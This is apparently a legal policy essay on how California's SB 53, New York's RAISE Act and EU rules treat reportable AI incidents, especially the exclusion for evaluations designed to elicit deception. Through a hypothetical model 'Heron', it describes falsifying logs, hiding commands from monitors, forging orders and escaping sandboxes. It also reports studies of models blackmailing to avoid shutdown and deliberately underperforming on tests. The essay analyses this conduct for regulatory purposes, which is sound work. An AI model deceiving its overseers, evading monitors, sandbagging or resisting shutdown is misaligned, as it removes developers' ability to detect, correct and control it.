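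This reply shows that the clause can work, but it does not fully answer the objection. Health authorities often want reports of suspected cases, whereas SB 53 requires developers to report only incidents they have discovered. A developer may report a suspicion, but the text does not clearly require this. New York's law is better on this point because a reasonable belief is enough to start its deadline, though the belief must cover every element, including the increase in catastrophic risk.

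The clause may also discourage developers from looking closely. If the engineer's managers end the investigation after a week, they may never know enough to have to report. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that a company has a reason to skip a risk assessment, or do it badly, if the duty to report depends on carrying one out and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

One solution is to require less knowledge at the start. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a developer could send a simple notice first and a fuller report later if a fast report would get in the way of dealing with an incident. This would also help with the trade groups' complaint that a developer might not know all the facts by the 15-day deadline.

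Another solution is to drop the risk element. A federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would do something like this, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a non-lawyer's summary. Developers would have to report loss of control with "no showing of catastrophic risk", and the summary mentions no such condition for deception. Officials would receive more reports of trivial deception, but they could judge the risk themselves. The developer would still have to work out whether Heron or a faulty script had deleted the six lines.

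## The exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) limits its deception clause to deception "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". These words could exempt all safety testing, only tests built to make a model deceive its developer, or only the particular deception that a test's designers planned for. The text best supports the second reading, under which a test built to make Heron falsify its log is exempt, but a hacking test in which Heron hides its cheating is not.

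### What each word covers

SB 53 does not define "evaluation". The most relevant text is its definition of "deploy", which excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for "developing or evaluating" it. Listing developing and evaluating separately suggests that they are different activities, and therefore that a training run is not an evaluation, even if an automatic grader scores every attempt. The argument is not decisive, because one activity can be both. When engineers pause training to test a partly trained model, those tests are evaluations in any ordinary sense, but the training between them probably isn't.

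The evaluation also has to be under way when the deception happens. Suppose an engineer reads last month's logs to judge how honest Heron was in its everyday work, and finds a falsified entry. She is evaluating Heron, but Heron falsified the entry earlier, while doing a real job. If her later review counted as the evaluation, any deception would become exempt once someone looked for it.

"Designed to" refers to the purpose of a test. Suppose a badly written coding test rewards Heron for hiding failed commands, and Heron hides them in 90 of 100 runs. The exclusion would not cover this test, because nobody designed it to elicit deception. The purpose must also exist before the run, so the developer cannot make the test qualify by calling it a deception test afterwards. A dated test plan would be good evidence of what the engineers intended.

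It is less clear whose purpose counts. Suppose a university writes questions to elicit deception, Heron's developer uses some of them only to compare how quickly two models write code, and Heron deceives the developer while answering. The exclusion refers to the design of an evaluation rather than of its questions, so the purpose of whoever set up the run seems to matter more. The developer could reply that the questions elicited deception, as the university intended.

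To "elicit" a behaviour is to draw it out, so a program that scans Heron's everyday work for signs of deception doesn't elicit deception. A developer therefore can't exempt its internal use of Heron by monitoring that use continuously and calling the monitoring an evaluation.

"This behavior" refers to the conduct described earlier in the clause, deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. A test of whether Heron lies to customers is not designed to elicit that kind of deception, so the exclusion arguably would not apply if Heron falsified its developer's log during the test.

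Read literally, "this behavior" would cover only the subversion of real controls. Engineers rarely want a test to cause that, so they usually build a mock log or monitor that protects nothing. An exclusion limited to real controls would cover hardly any tests, so "this behavior" must also include subverting mock controls.

"Context" is broader than "during", and its limits matter most when a test spills over into something else:

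- The engineers end a deception test and ask Heron, in a new session, whether it edited the log. Heron lies. If they planned the interview as part of the test, the lie is still within its context.
- Heron leaves a note in a shared folder during a deception test. A week later, a copy of Heron doing real maintenance reads the note and uses it to hide commands from the monitor. The method came from a test, but the copy deceived its developer at work, so the exclusion should not apply.
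- Heron breaks out of the deception test's sandbox and falsifies the logs on the company's own servers. The developer could argue that this is all one context, because it would not have happened without the test. But then the context would have no end, and Heron could stay hidden on those servers for a year without the exclusion running out.

A workable limit is to apply the exclusion only to systems that the engineers made part of the test. SB 53 does not state this limit, but it follows fairly naturally from the word "designed", because the engineers did not design an evaluation of servers that they never meant Heron to reach.

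### Three readings of the exclusion

The readings differ in how much weight they give to the words after "evaluation":

- The any-test reading exempts deception in any safety test, whatever the test is for.
- The deception-test reading exempts deception only in tests built to make a model deceive its developer.
- The specific-deception reading exempts only the particular deception that the test's designers set out to provoke.

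Supporters of the any-test reading can point out that evaluators try to bring out the worst a model can do, so in a loose sense every safety test is designed to elicit misbehaviour. The reading is also easy to apply, because nobody has to sort tests by purpose.

Reading the exclusion to cover all testing would leave the words "designed to elicit this behavior" without effect, and courts generally avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. If the legislature had wanted to exempt all testing, it could have stopped at "evaluation". It did roughly that in the definition of "deploy", where the purpose of the third party's evaluation makes no difference. An exemption for all testing would also fit badly with the courts' duty to construe SB 53 liberally, because it would exclude the setting in which developers look hardest for dangerous behaviour.

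Under the deception-test reading, every word has a purpose. "Evaluation" keeps ordinary work out of the exemption, "designed" keeps out accidental deception, and "this behavior" keeps out tests of other things, such as hacking skill. The reading's main weakness is that it depends on the purpose of a test, which the developer chooses and writes down. It also exempts deception the developer did not expect. If engineers expect Heron to delete a line from a mock log, and Heron instead invents a new method of deception, the exclusion still applies because they built the test to elicit deception.

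Under the specific-deception reading, the developer would have to consider that surprise for reporting. Arnold and Llerena come closest to this reading. Discussing the July 2026 test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, they argue that OpenAI had not designed it to elicit "this specific" deceptive technique. As far as they knew, the test measured hacking skill on a set task in a controlled environment and was not designed with an attack on a real company in mind. But their conclusion also follows from the deception-test reading, because a test designed only to measure hacking skill is not designed to elicit deception of any kind.

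The purpose of incident reporting gives the specific-deception reading some support, since officials learn more from behaviour that surprised the engineers than from behaviour they planned for. The wording supports it less, because the clause uses "techniques" for a model's methods but "behavior" for what the evaluation elicits. "Behavior" more naturally means the general kind of conduct, and the legislature could have written "these techniques" if it had meant the particular method.

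The specific-deception reading is also hard to apply. If the engineers expected Heron to delete log lines and it changed the lines' timestamps instead, whether this was the planned deception depends on how precisely one describes the plan. A cautious developer would write "any deception of the monitor" in every plan, and this reading would then produce the same results as the deception-test reading.

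The deception-test reading is therefore the best of the three, provided that "context" covers only the systems set up for the test. The exclusion then applies if a model uses an unexpected trick inside the staged environment, but not if it attacks the developer's real monitoring.

### The readings applied to six cases

In each of these cases, Heron deceives its developer to get around a control or hide something from the monitor.

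| Case | Any-test reading | Deception-test reading | Specific-deception reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation scenario: engineers warn Heron that the monitor will block its work and leave the log open to editing. Heron deletes lines. | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Hacking test: Heron copies the answer key and deletes the lines that show it. | Excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Deception test with a surprise: engineers expect Heron to edit the log. Heron instead forges an order from the head of safety to switch off the monitor. | Excluded | Excluded if the forged order stays within the systems set up for the test | Not excluded |
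| Training run: Heron learns to hide failed commands because this raises its score. | Arguable, because a grader scores each attempt | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Covert check during internal use: engineers slip a fake task with a planted password into Heron's real work, to see whether it will use the password and hide this. It does. | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Outside evaluator's test: a nonprofit hired by the developer tests whether Heron will fail dangerous tasks on purpose to stay below a safety threshold. It does. | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

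"Not excluded" does not mean reportable. A copied answer key may be too trivial to demonstrate increased catastrophic risk, for example.

The hacking test is probably the most important case in the table, because developers run many capability evaluations and pressure to score well can lead a model to cheat. The developer has to ask what the cheating shows about Heron under the other two readings, but not under the any-test reading.

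A developer should not be able to avoid that question just by adding a sentence to every test plan saying that the test also checks for deception. An evaluation designed to elicit deception needs a feature that prompts it, such as a warning about the monitor, a reward for hiding something or a log deliberately left open. If the engineers could delete the added sentence without changing anything else about the test, the sentence played no part in the design.

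Some tests have two purposes. Suppose the engineers are measuring Heron's hacking skill but also leave the answer key within reach, to see whether Heron will take it and hide that it did. They designed part of this test to elicit deception, and SB 53 does not require that to be the test's only purpose. The exclusion should cover Heron's attempt to hide that it took the key. It is harder to justify extending the exclusion to an unrelated deception in the same test, such as Heron disguising an attempt to reach the internet.

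In broad red-teaming, the case for applying the exclusion is stronger if the tester's instructions list deceiving the monitor as one of the failures she should try to provoke. It is stronger still if she writes prompts to provoke that deception.

Deception can also fall under the exclusion when it occurs in a rerun of a test. If Heron hides its cheating in a hacking test, a careful developer will repeat the test to see how often this happens. The engineers now want to see deception, so they have arguably designed the repeat runs to elicit it. The original run stays outside the exclusion because they had no such purpose at the time. The repeat runs can still serve as evidence. If Heron hides its cheating in 40 of 100 repeats, none of the 40 is a separate incident, but together they may help to show that the original run demonstrated a serious risk.

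The covert check is exempt even though it happens during real work, because the engineers planted the task to see what Heron would do. If Heron then hides a command in the next job in the queue, which a colleague needs done, the exemption does not apply, because no one designed that job as a test.

The exclusion applies in the same way to a test written by an outside evaluator, because it refers to "an evaluation" without specifying who must design it. The test's purpose still matters, so if the nonprofit had been measuring hacking skill and Heron had hidden its cheating, the answers would be the same as for the developer's own hacking test.

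### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

The best-known staged test of this sort is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model read messages showing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. The researchers deliberately left it few options other than accepting the shutdown or doing something harmful to prevent it.

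Many models threatened to expose the affair. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

SB 53's duties had not yet begun at the time of the experiment. If a developer repeated it today with a model that the law covers, the result would not be a critical safety incident. The executive is fictional, so nobody is harmed. The researchers also built the scenario to provoke misconduct, and the exclusion seems meant for this kind of test.

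Strictly, though, the deception clause would not apply even without the exclusion, because blackmail is a threat and the target was a fictional executive, not the model's developer. The exclusion would matter only if the model also deceived its developer, for instance by deleting the blackmail message from the researchers' records. The any-test reading would exempt this. The deception-test reading would exempt it only if the researchers had built the scenario to test for concealment as well as blackmail.

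A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, matches the exclusion more closely. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Across 26 evaluations, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13% of the time. After training intended to stop this, the rate fell to 0.4%. In one scenario, o3 gave wrong answers on a chemistry test on purpose after reading that a model that did too well would not be released.

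If a model covered by SB 53 did the same, its developer would not have to file an incident report under any of the three readings, whether the rate was 0.4% or 13%. The exclusion would apply because the researchers built the scenario to find out whether a model would hide its ability from its testers.

A model may behave differently if it suspects a test. When Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 consider whether its situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded it was being tested. The exclusion depends on the actual setting, not on what the model concludes about it. If Heron deceives its developer during real work because it mistakes the work for a test, the exclusion does not apply.

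### When the words entered the bill

The exclusion was in the bill by July 8, 2025. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the July 16 hearing, gives it in the same words as the enacted law. The analysis's subject line still describes the bill as being about CalCompute (a proposed public computing cluster), foundation models and whistleblowers, which suggests that incident reporting had been added fairly recently.

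The committee's July and September summaries of the bill repeat the exclusion without explaining it, and the findings at the start of the Act do not explain it either. The committee took up the bill again on September 11 because of substantial amendments on the Assembly floor, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the hearing. It limited formal testimony to two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each, which left little time to discuss the exclusion.

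The exclusion probably exists because the deception clause in the July text did not yet require increased catastrophic risk. Without the exclusion, a developer would have had to report every staged test in which a model successfully deceived it. A developer that staged 1,000 tests and saw deception in 13% of them would have had to report 130 incidents.

The risk element, added later, weakens the case for a broad exclusion. Developers no longer need the any-test reading to avoid reporting trivial deception in a hacking test, because the risk element already excludes it. The any-test reading would now matter mainly when deception in a test demonstrated a serious risk, which is when a report would be most useful.

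The threshold category that the committee added in July also shows that the committee was willing to make some test results reportable while keeping the exclusion for deception tests. A developer could reply that the legislature, by dropping the category, showed that it no longer wanted reports about testing. That inference is weak because the category concerned what models could do rather than whether they deceived anyone, and the legislature did not change the exclusion's wording.

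### How officials, lawyers and companies describe it

Cal OES's public instructions do not interpret the exclusion. Its reporting page, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to the portal and refers readers to the text of the law. SB 53 does not require the reporting form to record whether an incident happened during an evaluation. A developer that reported deception in a hacking test would have to explain why the event qualifies, including why the exclusion did not apply.

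The California Department of Technology takes public comments on the law's definitions through an online form. The form has no heading for critical safety incidents, so a commenter could raise the exclusion only under the heading for optional input.

The closest thing to an official position is a statement by Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, at a hearing on August 10, 2026. He said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement mentions the exclusion. "Threshold" seems more likely to refer to the amount of harm or risk than to the setting in which the break-in happened. If Cal OES did rely on the exclusion, it must have read the provision broadly,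 because the test measured hacking skill.

Summaries of the law treat the exclusion inconsistently. Mission Local says reportable incidents happen "outside of an evaluation", which is the any-test reading. It also extends the exclusion to physical injury and death, although the exclusion applies only to the deception clause. The law firm Davis Polk quotes most of the deception clause but omits the exclusion, so a reader would think deception in any test could be reportable. The online summary *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* quotes the exclusion in full in its long version but omits it from the short one.

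The Assembly Select Committee on Cybersecurity and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published a background paper for the August hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). It describes reportable incidents as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and omits the deception clause. The paper also calls the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in a "safety evaluation". That label would be enough to exempt any deception in the test under the any-test reading, but under the deception-test reading the exemption would depend on what OpenAI designed the test to elicit.

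Developers could publish their own interpretations. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The framework doesn't have to define an evaluation, but a developer could state there that it will treat deception in a capability evaluation as potentially reportable. That statement would bind the developer to some extent, because large developers face penalties for not complying with their own frameworks. A cautious company therefore has a reason to leave the point vague.

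New York's new office could interpret the same words in its rules before any California court does, but its interpretation would not bind California.

The California legislature could also rewrite the exclusion. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, promised a "comprehensive" package of AI bills in the next session at an oversight hearing on October 27 (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). A short amendment could resolve most of the ambiguity, for example by limiting the exclusion to deception that testers set out to provoke under a written plan dated before the run.

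## New York's first definition, which had no evaluation exclusion

Before New York adopted California's definition of a reportable incident, its legislature passed its own, which did not exempt tests. Under that definition, a developer would probably have had to report a model that escaped from a test and broke into another company's server, even if nobody was hurt. The amended RAISE Act requires that report only if the model also deceived the developer.

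### What the 2025 text covered

The legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025 under the bill numbers S6953-B and A6453-B. The Assembly's print, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), calls the reportable event a "safety incident". An event could qualify as a "known incidence of critical harm". It could also qualify by providing "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", if it was one of four kinds of incident:

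- a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user";
- theft, misappropriation, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls", including controls on modifying a model;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it. An earlier State Senate print of the bill had required only "limited human intervention", so the definition had narrowed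 before the bill passed.

Evidence of increased risk was enough for any of the four kinds of incident, even if nobody was hurt. An incident could also count before the developer had released the model. Developers had to write a safety protocol before deploying a model, but the duty to report covered each safety incident "affecting the frontier model" and did not mention deployment.

The drafters' definition of "deploy" excludes using a model in order to evaluate it, but their definition of a safety incident has no such exception. A court would probably have treated the difference as deliberate. Whether a developer had to report misbehaviour in a test therefore depended mostly on what counted as a user's request and what counted as evidence of increased risk.

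### Whether a test prompt is a user's request

The 2025 text does not define "user". Its description of safety protocols refers to a model evading "the control of its large developer or user", which suggests that developers and users are distinct. If so, an engineer who tests Heron for its developer is not a user, and no user has requested anything Heron does in her test. Even solving the exercise she set could count as unrequested behaviour, and only the requirement for evidence of increased risk would keep it from being reportable.

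The definition of "deploy" supports the opposite view. It covers using a model, with an exception for evaluating it that would be unnecessary if evaluation were not a kind of use. An engineer who evaluates Heron is therefore using it, which makes her a user in the ordinary sense. This is the better view, because the category seems meant to separate what people told a model to do from what it did on its own, and that difference matters as much in a test as anywhere else.

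If a tester is a user, the 2025 text would treat misbehaviour she requested differently from misbehaviour she only gave the model a reason for, whereas the evaluation exclusion can cover both. When a red-teamer tells Heron to falsify a log and it does, Heron has acted at her request. When engineers leave the log open to editing and warn Heron that a monitor will block its work, they have given it a reason to edit the log but have not asked it to.

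If an engineer asks Heron to break into a practice server and it breaks into a hospital's server to find the password, she requested only the first break-in. A developer could argue that a request to complete a task includes every step the model takes to complete it. But AI agents nearly always act in pursuit of some task, so on that reading almost no behaviour would count as unrequested.

The category also leaves out some alarming test results. If a tester asks Heron to design a dangerous pathogen and Heron succeeds, it has done what a user requested. Unless a control failed or someone used the model without authorisation, the developer would have had no safety incident to report, even if the test produced strong evidence of risk.

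### A provoked deception and an unplanned escape

In the first case, engineers set up a mock log in a sandbox and warn Heron about the monitor. Heron deletes incriminating lines in 35 of 100 runs. Nobody asked it to, so the behaviour is unrequested. It is not a critical failure of controls, because the mock log protects nothing. The developer would have to report the result only if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

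The developer could argue that it did not, because a test that goes to plan is not an "incident", because the previous model deleted lines just as often, or because Heron is too weak a hacker for its dishonesty to matter much. The last argument would fail if Heron could carry out major cyberattacks, since a capable model that hides its commands is more likely to commit serious crimes unsupervised. The 2025 text also required an "increased" risk, but not a material increase, so a small one might have been enough.

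The first test to show that a very capable model will hide its actions would probably have been reportable. Repeats with the same result usually would not have been, because they add little evidence that the risk has increased further. So even without an evaluation exclusion, a developer that ran thousands of routine deception tests might not have had to file thousands of reports. But it would have had to judge within 72 hours what each new result showed.

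In the second case, engineers ask Heron to attack a practice server inside a sandbox. Heron finds a flaw in the sandbox's software, escapes and copies files from another company's server. It records every command accurately. The engineers disconnect it after 20 minutes, and nobody is hurt.

The incident fits two of the 2025 categories, because Heron did something nobody requested and the sandbox, a technical control, failed. A sandbox exists to keep a model away from outside systems, so letting Heron reach one is a serious failure by any ordinary standard, though the developer might argue that it was not "critical". The weights category does not apply, because Heron's weights stayed on the developer's computers.

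The evidence of risk is also stronger than in the first case. Critical harm includes mass harm from a model committing crimes without meaningful human intervention, and Heron has broken into a real company's server unsupervised. The developer would probably have had to report the break-in. It could point out that copying a few files does far less than $1 billion in damage, but the break-in would still be good evidence that Heron could do something worse.

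Under the amended Act, the same escape is not reportable, because it harmed nobody and Heron did not deceive its developer. Deleting the evaluation exclusion would not make it reportable.

The controls category could even have covered failures in which a model did nothing wrong. If an engineer forgot to block the sandbox's internet connection, as the company's checklist required, an administrative control failed. The developer would have had to report the failure if the resulting events showed an increased risk of critical harm.

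### What New York took from SB 1047

Much of New York's first definition came from SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed that year. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted that the RAISE Act mirrored some of the bill's provisions. The incident definitions are especially close, with four very similar categories in SB 1047's definition of an "artificial intelligence safety incident". New York copied the phrase about a model acting "other than at the request of a user" and the list of ways in which a developer can lose control of its weights. It also copied the category for failed controls almost word for word, and shortened the one for unauthorised use, which in SB 1047 covered only use "to cause or materially enable critical harm".

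Under SB 1047, an incident had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm. New York changed the opening of the definition so that an incident only had to provide evidence of an increased risk. New York's text could therefore have covered Heron's attempt, during a test, to copy its own weights in a sandbox that engineers soon erased. SB 1047 arguably would not have, because the attempt revealed a danger without adding to it.

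SB 1047's wording was also harder to follow. It referred to an increased risk of critical harm "occurring by means of" the four categories, which could mean that the categories described how the eventual harm would come about rather than the incident itself. New York's text made clear that the incident had to belong to one of the categories.

Like New York's first definition, SB 53's deception clause depends on what an event "demonstrates" about risk. California added that wording in September 2025, three months after New York passed its bill, but the similarity does not prove that California borrowed the idea.

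### How California's text replaced it

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the bill's whole text with California's law or veto it. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise that used much of the California text but kept several of New York's provisions.

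The compromise was a chapter amendment, a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill after legislative leaders agree to pass a second bill changing it. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this as a process that Hochul has actively used instead of vetoing bills. She signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). Her signature made the original text law, including its definition of a safety incident. CounselStack, an online legal database, reproduces that definition as part of the General Business Law.

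Lawmakers introduced the amendment in the Assembly as A9449 the day before the 2026 session opened. The Senate version, S8828, followed on January 8 and became law on March 27, according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026). The text from the New York State Senate repeals the entire article containing the RAISE Act and replaces it with a new one, rather than editing the old definition.

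New York's first definition seems to have been formally in force for about a week. The original Act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was March 19, 2026. The amendment that postponed the start to January 1, 2027 became law eight days later.

The New York State Senate's statement on the signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, presents the law as stronger than California's. The additions it names include a dedicated office funded by developer fees and wider access to incident reports. These may make the reporting system work better, but they do not restore the events that the new definition leaves out.

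### What the amendment lost and gained

The table compares the two definitions. "Evidence of risk" stands for demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

| Event | Definition passed in 2025 | Amended definition |
|---|---|---|
| Heron edits a mock log in a test designed to provoke this | Reportable with evidence of risk | Not reportable, because of the evaluation exclusion |
| Heron hides its cheating from its developer in a hacking test | Reportable with evidence of risk | Reportable if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
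| Heron openly breaks out of a sandbox and hurts nobody | Reportable with evidence of risk | Not reportable |
| A thief copies Heron's weights and nobody is hurt | Reportable with evidence of risk | Not reportable |
| Heron ignores a stop command and a robotic arm breaks a technician's wrist | Reportable with evidence of risk | Reportable as loss of control causing injury |

The wrist injury shows that the amendment did not narrow the definition in every respect. Under the 2025 text, an injury to one person was reportable only if it also suggested a much larger danger. The amended definition also expressly mentions deception, and the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from at least 100 to more than 50. The law now lists evading control as a way a model can cause a catastrophe, whereas the 2025 text required a weapon or a crime.

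The amendment also changed which developers and models the duty covers. The 2025 duty applied to companies that had already trained a frontier model and had spent over $100 million on computing power for such training. The amended duty also applies to a company that is still training its first frontier model. The 2025 text covered smaller models made by distillation (training on a larger model's output) if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended Act covers a distilled model only if its own training passes the general threshold of 10^26 operations.

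The amended Act also dropped a duty to keep records of tests. The 2025 text required a large developer to record the tests and results it used to assess a model, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to keep the records for five years after the model was withdrawn. According to Morrison Foerster, the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Under the 2025 text, a developer could have owed up to $10 million for its first violation and up to $30 million for each one after that.

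For testing, removing the controls category probably matters more than adding the evaluation exclusion. Developers could often have argued that a staged deception did not show an increased risk, but this would have been much harder to argue about a model that had escaped its sandbox and broken into someone else's computers.

### The same words in three states

The codified text of the amended Act, the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), contains California's evaluation exclusion word for word, and the rest of the deception clause also matches SB 53. The exclusion can therefore be read in the same competing ways in New York as in California.

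The two states could still reach different answers. SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally and the amended RAISE Act does not, so a New York court would have one less reason to favour reporting in doubtful cases. The RAISE Act also does not protect whistleblowers. The earlier Senate print protected employees and contractors, but the legislature removed this protection before passing the bill. An engineer who thinks her company has misread the exclusion is therefore safer telling officials in California than in New York, at least under these two laws.

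Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The engrossed bill has the same four categories of critical safety incident and the same evaluation exclusion (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

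As with California's law, a reader who relies on a summary could miss the exclusion. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* includes it, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the deception clause without mentioning it.

In Illinois, by contrast, the engrossed text requires developers to report incidents to both the state Attorney General and the emergency management agency within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that one has occurred. From 2028, large developers must also hire independent auditors every year. The audits do not cover the reporting duty, but they do cover the requirement to have a safety framework, which must describe how the developer identifies critical safety incidents. An auditor could therefore notice that a company treats every test as exempt.

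A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would restore part of what New York gave up. It would make loss of control and unauthorised access to weights reportable even without a death or injury. Heron's 20-minute escape would probably count as a loss of control, even though it happened in a test. For deception, the bill keeps the evaluation exclusion in nearly the same words. It also covers only deception carried out in a certain manner, so it may keep California's risk element for deception, contrary to what the summary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* suggests.

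## Serious incidents under the EU Code of Practice

EU law defines a reportable incident by the harm that results, whereas the state laws list kinds of event. If Heron deceives its developer for a month and no harm results, there is no serious incident, whether the deception happened in a test, in training or in a customer's office. If a patient dies because of the deception, a developer that has signed the Code has committed to reporting the death, wherever the deception happened. The AI Act itself may require less, because it exempts much pre-release testing.

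### From the AI Act to the Code

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The article sets no deadline in days and does not list what a report must contain.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of the Act's definitions, it is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

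- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Any one of these results is enough, and the definition sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. If Heron wrecked €2 million of machinery while running a factory but hurt no one, that would probably count as serious harm to property. In California, the same accident would not fit any of the harm categories.

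The word "irreversible" narrows the infrastructure result considerably. If Heron shuts down a city's water pumps for six hours and engineers then restart them, the provider can argue that the disruption, though serious, was reversible. The provider would still have to report the shutdown if it made someone seriously ill.

The definition refers to an "AI system", although the reporting duty falls on providers of models. A model becomes part of a system when someone connects it to other components, such as a user interface or tools. The distinction between models and systems should rarely matter for incidents, because model weights cannot cause harm unless someone runs them. Heron would arguably be part of an AI system even in a sandbox, since it acts with some autonomy and its commands affect a virtual environment.

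Commitment 9 of the Code sets out the procedure for meeting this duty. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, reproduces the relevant chapter in *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under the chapter's glossary, terms defined in Article 3 of the Act keep the Act's meaning, which prevails over any competing interpretation of the Code. This rule covers "serious incident", but Article 3 doesn't define "deception" or "near miss", so those terms have the meanings that the Code's drafters gave them.

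### Deadlines and contents

Measure 9.3 of the Code sets the deadlines for a signatory's initial report, which apply "save in exceptional circumstances".

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline | In Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days | No |
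| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The signatory must report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm. Suppose a hospital's drug dispenser fails during a power cut while Heron is connected to it, and a patient dies. If the developer thinks Heron was probably responsible, it has 10 days to report. In California, it could argue that it had not yet discovered a critical safety incident.

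This lower standard of proof partly answers the objection that, under SB 53, a developer must finish investigating before it knows whether to report. But suspicion is enough only for the link between the model and the harm, and the harm itself must have occurred. If engineers find six lines missing from Heron's log and strongly suspect Heron, but nobody has been harmed, they have nothing to report under the Code.

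Measure 9.2 lists what a signatory must report. The initial report covers:

1. when the incident started and ended;
2. the harm and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. which model was involved;
5. what material is available on the model's involvement;
6. what the signatory has done or intends to do in response;
7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

Later reports add an analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. They also include any patterns found in monitoring after release that may be connected to the incident. The signatory may leave gaps in a report as long as it records them. This is far more detail than California's form requires, and it could help officials understand how a test went wrong.

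A signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, which means repairing the harm if possible and dealing with the related systemic risks. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If the developer learns on March 1, 2027 that Heron was involved in the patient's death, its initial report is due by March 11. If it resolves the incident on May 3, its final report is due by July 2. Signatories must keep their records for at least five years.

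Measure 9.1 covers how signatories find incidents. They review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents to them. They also consider the Code's methods for monitoring a model after release, such as collecting user feedback. Most of these methods are ways to find harm among the public, and none is a review of test logs. The drafters apparently expected most serious incidents to happen after release, even though Commitment 9 also covers development.

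One of the chapter's recitals (the introductory statements that guide its interpretation) supports keeping good records during tests. It warns that information about the events leading up to an incident may be scattered or overwritten by the time the signatory learns of it, and asks signatories to have processes for preserving that information in place beforehand. For example, a developer that erased Heron's sandbox every evening would find it hard to reconstruct an escape if it learned a week later that the escape had injured someone.

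### Cybersecurity breaches that hurt nobody

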